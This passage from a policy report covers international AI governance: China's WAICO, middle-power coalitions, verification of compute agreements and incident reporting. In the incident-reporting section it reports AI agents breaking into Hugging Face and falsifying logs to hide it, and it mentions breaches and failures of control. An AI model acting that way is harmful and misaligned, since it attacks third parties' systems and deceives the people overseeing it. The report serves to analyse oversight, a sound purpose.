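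Kazakhstan wants some of the advantages of hosting. The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting* (2026) reported that its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to hold WAICO's first meeting in Astana and to host an office for Central Asia. A founding member of a new organisation has a better chance of shaping it than a latecomer to an old one, as Kazakhstan's long wait for a regional group at the IAEA illustrates. If WAICO accepted such offers from several members, it would depend less on Shanghai.

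These influences also affect the UN. Of its 193 members, the United States is responsible for 22% of the regular budget and China for about 20%. If either pays late, the UN has to cut or delay its work. Small countries have an equal vote in the General Assembly but less influence over what the UN can afford.

Still, hosting an organisation does not guarantee a state the outcomes it wants. The United States hosts the UN General Assembly, yet it lost the vote on the scientific panel by 117 to 2.

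### Help for poorer countries, and influence for China

China says WAICO is for developing countries. Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills and institutions in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Its membership and emphasis on access are consistent with this aim.

Critics see WAICO as a way for Beijing to build influence outside the UN. Before the signing, Outlook Business called it a test of whether China could turn its economic power into lasting influence over the rules for AI. The critics' view has some support, because the UN dialogue, which met nine days before the signing in Shanghai, also covers open AI models and ways to make different systems work together. China could have offered its money and engineers to existing UN agencies instead.

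China's defenders can answer that the UN dialogue is only a meeting, while a permanent organisation can run courses, maintain standards and perhaps share computing power. The two need not be rivals. Guterres attended the signing, and Russia's foreign ministry said WAICO should treat the UN as the central forum for AI and support negotiations there, according to Rambler's *Россия присоединилась к созданию новой мировой организации по искусственному интеллекту*. Both are encouraging, but neither shows what members would do if the UN and WAICO adopted conflicting standards.

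Joining WAICO is poor evidence that a country has taken China's side, because members have aims of their own. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said participation would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets (Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*). Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-backed initiative on AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing, only three weeks before it joined WAICO (Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026)). The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed for Kazakhstan both times.

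China can help developing countries and gain influence over them at the same time, as the United States could with the help it offered in New Delhi. The value of such help for safety depends on whether it leaves a government able to judge the technology for itself. WAICO would be hard to call an instrument of Chinese policy if it taught officials to test any model and published poor results for a Chinese one. If its courses mainly taught people to install Chinese models on Chinese chips, members would gain useful technology but little ability to check its safety.

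A serious incident at a Chinese developer would be a harder test, because WAICO's members would need information from their host about one of its own companies. China has agreed to a channel for warning the United States of such incidents, but its account of WAICO does not promise the other members the same warning. A duty to warn them would restrict China much less than a limit on training, and it would show that membership brought some protection as well as access.

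### Many members or firm obligations

The timetable of the UN's scientific panel suggests that size is not always the problem. The UN went from a general commitment to the scheduled launch of a report in about 21 months, while China's smaller organisation was still getting started nearly 16 months after China proposed it. Still, Annalena Baerbock, who was president of the General Assembly until September 2026, has remarked on how difficult it is to get 193 members to agree, and the usual objection to the UN is that a very large group can agree only on something weak. Most governments could accept the panel because it required almost nothing of them.

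A binding rule would be different. Suppose a rule's strictness can range from 0 to 10, and the United States would accept a 1, China a 2 and all other states a 5. Suppose also that a rule's effect is its strictness multiplied by the percentage of world compute it covers, and that 72% of compute is in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere.

| Agreement | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
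| All states, at the level the United States accepts | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| All except the United States, at the level China accepts | 28 × 2 | 56 |
| All except the United States and China | 18 × 5 | 90 |
| A minimum for everyone, with stricter rules for the willing | (72 × 1) + (10 × 2) + (18 × 5) | 182 |

The weak universal rule does better than either of the stricter rules with fewer members, because it covers American developers. The combination does best, so states could adopt a minimum at the UN and let smaller groups adopt stricter rules.

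The strictness levels are invented, and the result depends on them. If the United States accepted nothing, the universal rule would have no effect and the combination would fall to 110. The calculation also ignores leakage and assumes that safety depends on total effort. If safety depends instead on the least strict state, stricter rules elsewhere would add little.

A large majority can also adopt a strict treaty without the states it most needs. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons completely. None of the nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none has joined. The treaty's supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, but it has not obliged any state to give them up. The General Assembly could produce a similar treaty on frontier AI over American and Chinese objections, but data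 centres in those two countries would continue to operate as before.

It is easier to get many states to accept a binding duty when it places little burden on them. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986, and Swedish monitors detected the radiation before Moscow announced the accident. On 26 September, the IAEA's members adopted a convention on early notification, which entered into force in October. It requires a state that has a nuclear accident to warn other states that might be affected, and the Soviet Union joined it.

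A similar convention on AI would have covered the Medicare breach if it had required governments to pass on warnings from their companies. It would suit the UN, because an AI agent can break into a computer in any country, including one with no AI industry. The nuclear convention covers accidents that release radiation across borders, which other countries can detect for themselves, but an AI developer may be the only one that knows about a breach. An AI convention would therefore depend on the kind of domestic reporting rules that Triolo recommended for the channel between the United States and China.

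## Agreements led by middle powers

A middle power cannot stop a frontier training run, because almost none take place on its territory. To reduce the danger, it has to influence American and Chinese developers or their governments. It could set conditions on access to its market, withhold something developers need, pool expertise with other countries, mediate between Washington and Beijing, or write rules that both later adopt.

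### What each method requires

Covi Franklin (2026) proposes that middle powers require every developer operating in their territory to disclose its safety practices and report incidents. A developer will comply only if access to the market is worth more to it than compliance costs. Suppose changing its model to meet a stricter rule would cost a company 5, and the market in each of five countries is worth 2 to it. No country could impose the rule alone, because the company would do better by leaving. If three countries imposed it together, their markets would be worth 6, so the company would comply.

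The company would probably also sell the safer model in the other two countries, which would benefit without having to quarrel with Washington. That makes the group fragile. If one of the three dropped the rule because of American tariffs, the remaining two would be worth only 4 and the company could leave. The countries also have to be willing to go without the product. In 2024, Meta said it would not release an image-handling version of its Llama model in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A duty to report incidents would cost a company much less than changing its model, so a smaller group could impose it.

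A few middle powers control supplies that developers cannot yet replace. The most important are TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes commercially. A threat to withhold these machines would work only if the Netherlands could withstand the American response. ASML makes the machines' light source in California, where the US government could interfere with production. Withholding the machines would also take effect slowly, since chips already in data centres would keep running. So far, the Netherlands has restricted sales to China under American pressure, which has helped the United States in its race with China.

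Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a friendlier bargain, in which middle powers help the United States compete with China and get equal access to frontier AI in return. This might protect their economies, but they would be using their leverage to speed up American AI development.

Pooling expertise requires less power over anyone else. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the expected capital spending of five American technology companies in 2026 at more than $700 billion, which no coalition of middle powers could match. But testing a model costs far less than training one. A group of countries could afford excellent testers, but they would also need developers to give them access before release and an authority that could act on a bad result.

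A mediator needs both sides to trust it and to want an agreement they can't reach alone. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies middle powers in this role and calls them "technological swing states". Franklin thinks the rift between the United States and its allies, over Greenland among other things, could make Beijing less suspicious of European governments. That may be true, but the United States and China set up their dialogue and incident channel without a mediator. Their need for one might grow if the trade truce collapsed and their economic officials stopped meeting.

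If a group of states writes rules before the major powers join, those rules need to do some good in the meantime. Otherwise, the group's members bear the burden of the rules for years while they wait. The group also has to offer the major powers a reason to join later, such as a working inspection system or a market that their companies want to enter.

### Canada and the coalition proposals

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called for middle powers to work together through "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he wants countries to avoid having to choose between dominant states and the companies that own the largest data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. Under this approach, the coalition for reducing dependence on foreign chips would differ from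 the one for making models safer, according to *Carney's Variable Geometry Needs Constraints in the AI Age*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI.

BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that policy advisers and advocates meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June discussed a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China and possibly led by Canada. One adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development today, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the necessary chips. The speakers were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how much support the idea has in government. In the same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

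By late October, the Canadian government had floated a "technology stability board" to regulate AI models internationally, as BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reported. The proposed board is based on the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. There, financial authorities from the G20 economies, including the United States and China, agree on standards and promise to adopt them at home, but the board cannot legally compel them to do so. A similar board for AI could spread good rules quickly among willing governments, but it would reach most frontier developers only if American and Chinese regulators joined.

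Canadian AI minister Evan Solomon said such a board might come about through the G7 or the G20. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and has promised to put AI at the centre of its presidency. On 1 December, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had asked the UK AI Security Institute to develop international standards with industry and to offer its expertise to other countries. Britain and Canada had renewed their partnership in October. They agreed to work on compatible security standards, share information and explore coordinated tests, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

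Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which launched at the UN General Assembly on 21 September, as The St Kitts Nevis Observer reported. On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies and four civil society organisations. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, to publishing non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and to supporting independent evaluation. The signatories also want early warnings of serious cyber incidents and failures of control over AI, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*

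The Paris Call's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, some of the companies whose conduct matters most. The published list does not include the American or Chinese governments, Google or Meta. The promises are voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the contents but expected the promises to fail without regulators to follow up.

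Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that oppose the development of superintelligence, propose the most drastic plan. They want middle powers to form a coalition that would deter any country, including the United States and China, from building it. The coalition could borrow its inspection rules from a draft such as that of Scher and colleagues. But that draft starts with the consent of the United States and China, whereas the coalition would have to threaten them, if necessary with sabotage of critical digital infrastructure.

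### Leicht's critique and the replies

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) argues that middle powers should give up trying to influence frontier AI development. Leicht expects that a developer seriously burdened by a European rule would enlist the US government against it. The EU's data protection rules spread abroad while mid-level officials handled the details and few politicians were watching, but AI now gets too much attention for that to work again.

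Leicht also thinks the strategy backfires. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import, and middle-power governments distrust advisers who want them to use scarce leverage on a global cause. He calls using chip supplies as leverage "economically suicidal", though he thinks a desperate government might try it. He credits Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about what coercion would take, but thinks their coalition would collapse because each member could gain so much by defecting.

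He thinks safety advocates should help their countries prepare for AI built elsewhere, by strengthening defences against misuse and protecting people from economic disruption. Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Anthonio Oladimeji, who writes about AI policy from a Nigerian perspective, replies that national interest and global safety are hard to separate. A Nigerian official who understands how AI can escape oversight can protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations. In another reply, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model has given middle powers a rare opportunity to coordinate, because the threat is visible and companies are willing to cooperate.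 Franklin suggests that if middle powers and China had already agreed on basic safeguards, a later American administration that wanted to repair its alliances might accept them.

Leicht's argument is strongest against attempts to force limits on American training. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" in November fits Leicht's prediction, and it is hard to see which European or Canadian threat would change his position. The argument is weaker against incident reporting. After the Medicare breach, Australia had an interest of its own in demanding faster warnings, and OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a reporting law.

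### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues took up Leicht's challenge by examining what middle powers have put into law. They studied nineteen countries and territories plus the EU, none of which hosted a frontier developer by their definition. They chose the sample for its regional spread and the languages they could read, then checked its variety by scoring each jurisdiction on factors such as economic weight, computing infrastructure and participation in international AI governance. Scores ranged from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France.

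They then searched for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded who had the duty under each provision and how much legal force it had, and noted where a thorough search found nothing. The search covered texts published by 30 July 2026 and found 101 relevant instruments, 20 of them binding. Only five of the binding instruments, from four jurisdictions, define general-purpose AI or something close to it.

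| Position in July 2026 | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Binding, economy-wide duties on developers to assess large-scale risks | European Union, South Korea |
| Binding rules that define general-purpose AI but place risk-assessment duties on others, such as internet services or courts | Australia, Brazil |
| Provisions in all four areas, but no binding law | Japan, Kenya |
| Only proposed laws | Chile, Nigeria |
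| No relevant provisions | South Africa |
| No binding domestic instrument that defines general-purpose AI | The other eleven, including Canada and the United Kingdom |

EU law also applies in France and Germany, two of the other eleven countries. Elsewhere, existing duties rarely produce information that another government could use. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 46% of them place the duty on a public body rather than a company.

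The EU ranks high partly because Schwab and colleagues used its AI Act to help define their categories. The sample also isn't representative of all middle powers. Still, if most of these governments cannot yet require developers to assess models at home, they will find it hard to demand this abroad. Schwab and colleagues argue that these governments can close many of the gaps without waiting for an international agreement. Middle powers acting alone cannot write a treaty that restrains frontier laboratories, but they could build the testing and reporting systems such a treaty would need.

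### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has already produced a binding AI treaty. Parties to its Framework Convention must make sure AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, consider whether some uses require a ban, and give people ways to challenge harmful decisions.

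The convention's exemptions exclude much of what matters for frontier safety. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model for internal use without the convention clearly requiring its government to intervene. Schwab and colleagues found no duties in the convention directed at general-purpose models, so it placed no such duties on the eight members of their sample that had negotiated or signed it.

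The United States helped to negotiate the convention and pressed for it to cover only public authorities. As a compromise, the convention places a weaker duty on private companies than on public authorities. The United States signed it in September 2024, under President Biden. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification in May 2026 counts towards the five but not the three.

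Most of the treaty's negotiators came from wealthy countries. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part, including five from Latin America but none from Africa or South Asia. A treaty led by middle powers can therefore leave out much of the world too. Okolo and Raji report a related objection, that poorer countries that copy European rules may lack the means to enforce them.

### The network of AI institutes

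Government testing institutes cooperate through a network that the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their names.

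The network's main practical work has been joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results. They began with publicly available models and tried tests in several languages. In July 2025, they moved on to AI agents, looking at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. These exercises were mainly meant to improve the tests, because a government can't tell which result to trust if two institutes get different answers from using different settings.

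The network's American member links it to the country with most frontier developers, but the network cannot make those developers open their models to foreign testers. Chatham House wants middle powers to prepare for crises through an existing information-sharing network, apparently this one, although the network's members did not set it up for political action. If the network tried to coordinate pressure on Washington, it might lose its American member. A separate group of middle powers could take the political decisions and leave the institutes to work on evidence.

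Southeast Asian governments have started the ASEAN AI Safety Network. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described it at a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He wanted permanent institutions so that work on AI risks would continue after changes of government.

### The Ottawa landmine treaty

Middle powers have led an important arms treaty before, the ban on anti-personnel landmines. In 1996, UN talks that required consensus produced only limits on these mines. That October, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria drafted the text, Norway hosted the final negotiations, and a worldwide coalition of campaigners kept pressing governments to act. These negotiations did not require consensus, so no single country could block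 the treaty.

The United States asked for exceptions to the Mine Ban Treaty, including one for the Korean Peninsula. The other negotiating governments refused, and it did not sign. China, Russia, India and Pakistan also did not join. But 122 governments signed in December 1997, and the treaty took effect in March 1999. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

Some non-members also changed their conduct. The open trade in these mines nearly ended, and the United States promised in 2014 not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula. The treaty was only part of the cause, because the United States had already stopped exporting them in 1992. The changes could also be reversed. President Trump cancelled the 2014 policy in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 but agreed in 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines there since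 its invasion.

Members also changed their minds when the danger increased. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, withdrew from the ban between December 2025 and February 2026. The ban had been a small sacrifice for them in peacetime, but it seemed a much larger one with a war nearby.

The Mine Ban Treaty is encouraging for middle powers, but it is a poor guide to frontier AI. Many of its members had mines of their own to destroy, so giving them up saved lives even though the states with the largest armies did not join. A coalition without the United States and China has much less frontier training to give up. Landmines are also cheap, and armies have other ways to defend ground, whereas governments expect AI to bring wealth and military power. Campaigners could publicize the injuries that mines caused, but a dangerous training run may leave no visible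 evidence until it is too late.

The landmine treaty is a better guide for incident reporting or independent testing, where each additional country does some good and nobody has to give up a valuable technology. Its negotiators refused to weaken the ban with exceptions for the United States, which then did not sign. When the Council of Europe's negotiators accepted exceptions that weakened their AI convention, the United States signed it but has not ratified it.

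### Whether middle powers have a conflict of interest

Middle powers have no frontier lead to protect, so they have one less reason to resist limits on training. But they have AI industries of their own. Canada announced that it was taking a stake in Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, on the first day of the October summit where it discussed AI regulation with the EU. Global News reported that the investment was $1.6 billion. Canada would therefore part-own a company that its proposed technology stability board might regulate. Cohere and France's Mistral AI both signed the Paris Call.

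The countries with the most leverage over the supply of AI hardware may be the least willing to use it. ASML, the Dutch supplier of chipmaking machines, earns more when chipmakers expand, and so do the Taiwanese and South Korean companies that supply AI data centres. The Netherlands could slow the AI race by withholding ASML's machines, but that would cut off one of its most successful companies from its customers.

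Dependence on American AI could also lead a middle power to soften a safety rule to keep its access, or to try to build its own frontier model, which would add another competitor to the race. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his country did not want to rely on the large American data-centre companies. Yet Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, several times the C$2 billion that the Canadian government promised for computing power in 2024. In June 2026, the US government halted the release of an Anthropic model, which showed that it can cut off technology other countries use.

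These conflicts differ between countries, so a coalition could divide the work to reduce them. Norway or Kenya could lead on incident reporting, for example, while Canada stayed out of any decision about Cohere.

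## Who checks compliance and who establishes the facts

Countries can divide the work of an agreement only if they believe one another's reports. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, citing the common concern that China might not pause too, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

The example of two states that create most of the risk gives an idea of how much doubt an agreement can survive. Each state gains 2 if both restrain themselves, and a state that restrains itself alone loses 2. If *p* is the chance that the other state complies, restraint is worth:

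2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2

A state will therefore join only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to comply. If it puts the chance at 40%, restraint has an expected value of −0.4, so the state does not join.

The rival's own assurance changes nothing, because a cheat would say the same. Suppose instead that inspectors catch three-quarters of violations and never accuse an innocent state. After a clean report, the chance that the rival is complying is:

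0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 73%

Restraint is then worth about 0.9. But if the rival can quietly suppress half of the findings against it, a clean report raises the chance only to 52%, and restraint is worth less than 0.1. A leading state that judges its own compliance can suppress every finding, so other states learn nothing from its clean record, and even an honest leader has no way to prove its honesty.

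### What inspectors could check

CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board uses "AI verification" to mean independently confirming how developers train a system, what it can do and whether they have tested it properly. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that declared computing is what its owner says it is and that nobody is doing large-scale computing without declaring it.

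| What inspectors check | Methods available in 2026 | Still research | What a check could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Counting serial numbers on site, reading shipping records | Remote monitoring that a rival would trust | How much computing power a state has |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, visits, shared cameras at the gates | Reliable ways to find small undeclared sites | Locations and layouts, including military ones |
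| Training runs | Declarations, staff interviews, whistleblowers | Devices that confirm what chips computed without showing the content | Training data, code and methods |
| Safety tests | Tests by an outside institute, if the developer gives it access | Proof that the tested model is the one in use | What a model can do and where its safeguards fail |

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess checks on AI chips that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. They rate visits as highly effective but costly and intrusive, and shipping records as easy to check but weak evidence. A newer method measures how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers at known locations. Since signals take time to travel, a fast answer means the chip is near the server. They rate this method as highly effective and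 not invasive, though export authorities don't yet use it. They think such checks could later help monitor an international agreement, but the United States would then have to accept them in its own data centres.

Existing AI chips are harder to track than new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments entitled to receive declarations should do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect new chips to be fairly easy to track because so few factories can make them. They think undeclared older chips would become the main weakness in verification as dangerous training came to need less computing power. An agreement would therefore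 be easier to check if governments reached it soon.

Visits to data centres are the most familiar method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that they can be deployed now, but that they need a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Two governments could also jointly watch what enters and leaves a site, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at missile plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this would take less than two years to set up, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough.

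The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, have confidential computing, which can support a claim about a calculation without exposing the data. So far it works only on a limited scale and for information that isn't very sensitive.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would put simple monitoring devices in data centres and send their records to a separate facility that both sides had inspected. Computers there would check the records without showing them to either side. However, Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited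 even after five years. The understanding Trump and Xi reached on military decisions may therefore continue to depend on trust.

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues expect them to be ready first. The effectiveness of these methods is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### How nuclear safeguards work

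Most proposals for checking AI borrow from nuclear safeguards, which the IAEA uses to confirm that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find and leave cameras and seals in place between visits. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If the declaration and the findings don't match, the director general informs the agency's board. If the board finds that the state has broken its obligations, it refers the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

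North Korea went through all of these steps. It declared its nuclear material in May 1992, but the inspectors' samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two more sites, partly because of American satellite photographs, and North Korea refused. On 1 April the board voted 28 to 2 to refer the case to the Security Council, with China voting against. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme until the agreement broke down in 2002. The Security Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, days after North Korea tested a bomb.

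The inspectors found the discrepancy in less than a year. They could report it because no state has a veto on the IAEA board, whereas five states have one in the Security Council. In June 2011 the board voted 17 to 6 to refer Syria to the Security Council for secretly building a reactor. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Security Council did nothing, but every government knew what the inspectors had concluded. An AI agreement would do well to separate fact-finding from enforcement in the same way, so that a powerful state able to block a penalty could not also block the finding.

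The five recognised nuclear-weapon states face much weaker checks. The treaty does not oblige them to accept safeguards, but each has volunteered some civilian sites. The agency chooses which of these to inspect, and the state can take a site off the list. The United States made its offer in 1967, partly to answer complaints from countries such as West Germany that inspections would burden only their industries. These states may legally have nuclear weapons, so the agency would learn little from inspecting the volunteered sites and inspects few of them.

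An agency that copied nuclear safeguards exactly would be strictest with the countries that had the least to inspect, so a frontier AI agreement would need to apply its strictest checks to the countries doing the most frontier AI development.

### Rivals, an inspectorate or third states

The United States and China could monitor each other, submit to an international inspectorate, or ask other countries to do the checking.

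| Arrangement | Who sees the secrets | What other countries learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each major power monitors the other | Its main rival | Whatever the two choose to share | Access may end when relations worsen |
| An international inspectorate | Staff who answer to all members | The inspectorate's findings | Members can withhold money, access or powers |
| Third states | Officials both sides accept | Whatever the agreement lets those states publish | The checkers may depend on the states they check |

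Rivals have the strongest motive to inspect each other carefully. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. While the inspections lasted, other countries had no right to the results, even though a nuclear war would have affected them too.

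An international inspectorate could give every member the same findings and keep working when two of them fell out. It might also reach places that a treaty between governments could not. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. Inspectors could enter Taiwan's chip factories in a similar way. But the inspectorate would hold secrets from several countries, and each would worry about leaks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists the inspectorate's powers, its decision rules and the distribution of power between states as questions for further research, and the answers will determine whether the inspectorate is independent.

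The United States and China have tried relying on third states before. The Korean armistice of 1953, which American and Chinese commanders both signed, set up a commission to check that neither side was bringing in reinforcements. The American side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the other side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The two pairs often disagreed, and in 1956 the American-led command ended the inspections in South Korea. For AI, it would be better if both countries approved every inspecting state, even if that took longer. A neutral country could also host the shared facility that Harack and colleagues describe. But few countries have the skills to test frontier models, and most of these depend on American technology.

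States can also combine these arrangements. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, created a joint agency. Its inspectors from each country visit the other's sites, and the IAEA also inspects both countries. A combination would suit frontier AI best, because the two major powers would probably insist on carrying out their own inspections and everyone else would need a source of information that neither controlled.

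### Inspection in two AI proposals

The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for international staff but gives most of the power to the United States and China. Every member would have 120 days to register all groups of chips above the limit, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present for a medium-sized training run in any country and approve it in writing. Brazilian approval, for example, would not be needed for a run at an American laboratory.

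Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The executive council would have to approve it unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own data centres. If the council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in and could reject individual inspectors.

Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its default is the opposite. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a request is such a serious accusation. Still, an AI agreement could adopt the convention's default, and a major power would then need allies to keep inspectors out.

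The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting the United States and China each use their own intelligence services to verify compliance. The agreement's technical staff would give both countries all its information, unfiltered. If China blocked a visit, the United States would still have other evidence, and the refusal would look suspicious. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could presume that a state which won't cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Other members would not have an equal right to the information, so they would still depend on what the two council members told them.

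*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency. National regulators would oversee the developers in their own countries, and the agency would harmonise national rules and check that governments enforced them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share benefits. Belfield thinks AI is in one way easier to control than nuclear technology. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods covered by nuclear export rules, but only one to three companies can perform many of the steps in making AI chips.

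Belfield sets out five phases:

1. Run the first tests of frontier models.
2. Develop the network of AI safety institutes.
3. Develop safeguards through the AI summits.
4. Begin monitoring compliance.
5. Try out audits and inspections of data centres.

Governments have made progress on the first two. The third has stalled because the summits turned towards investment and development, and no international body has started the last two.

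Belfield's agency would rely on chip access for leverage, since countries without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips. This could put strong pressure on most countries, but the United States already has most of the chips and designs the best ones. China is already under American chip restrictions, so it might see certification as a way to make them permanent. The plan would need another source of leverage over these two countries, where inspections matter most.

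### Incident reporting as a minimum

Governments can warn each other of AI incidents without letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. Like the channel between the United States and China, these warnings require domestic reporting laws, a shared threshold for reporting, someone to notify and a way to protect sensitive information.

A domestic law should not rely only on what developers say about themselves. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A reporting office should therefore also accept warnings from victims and independent researchers.

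Public health offers a model for the shared threshold. After the SARS outbreak, governments revised the international health regulations in 2005 to cover more than a short list of diseases. A government now has 48 hours to assess a possible emergency by asking four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread to other countries?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

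If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24 hours. Under an AI version, governments could ask whether a system acted without permission, affected people or computers abroad, might still be active, or used a method that other systems could repeat. The Medicare breach would have met the first two conditions. If OpenAI had been given three days to tell the US government, and the government three days to assess the incident and pass on the warning, Australia would have known within six days of OpenAI recording the breach, instead of waiting at least 29 days.

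Some warnings should go beyond technical staff. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, the leaders of both countries should quickly learn of it. A government receiving a warning could promise to use it only for defence, which would make sensitive details safer to share.

Governments can still miss the deadlines. The WHO first learned of COVID-19 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority and from an outside alert service, before China formally shared information. The regulations already allowed the WHO to act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. An AI agreement could give a small secretariat the same right, which would make it harder for a major power to delay a warning by saying nothing.

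### Who says what the risks are

Inspectors can check whether a company stayed within a computing limit, but not whether the limit makes anyone safer. Baker and colleagues treat the second as a separate question. If a leading state could answer that question alone, it could set the limit just above the computing power its own companies were using, and they would pass every inspection.

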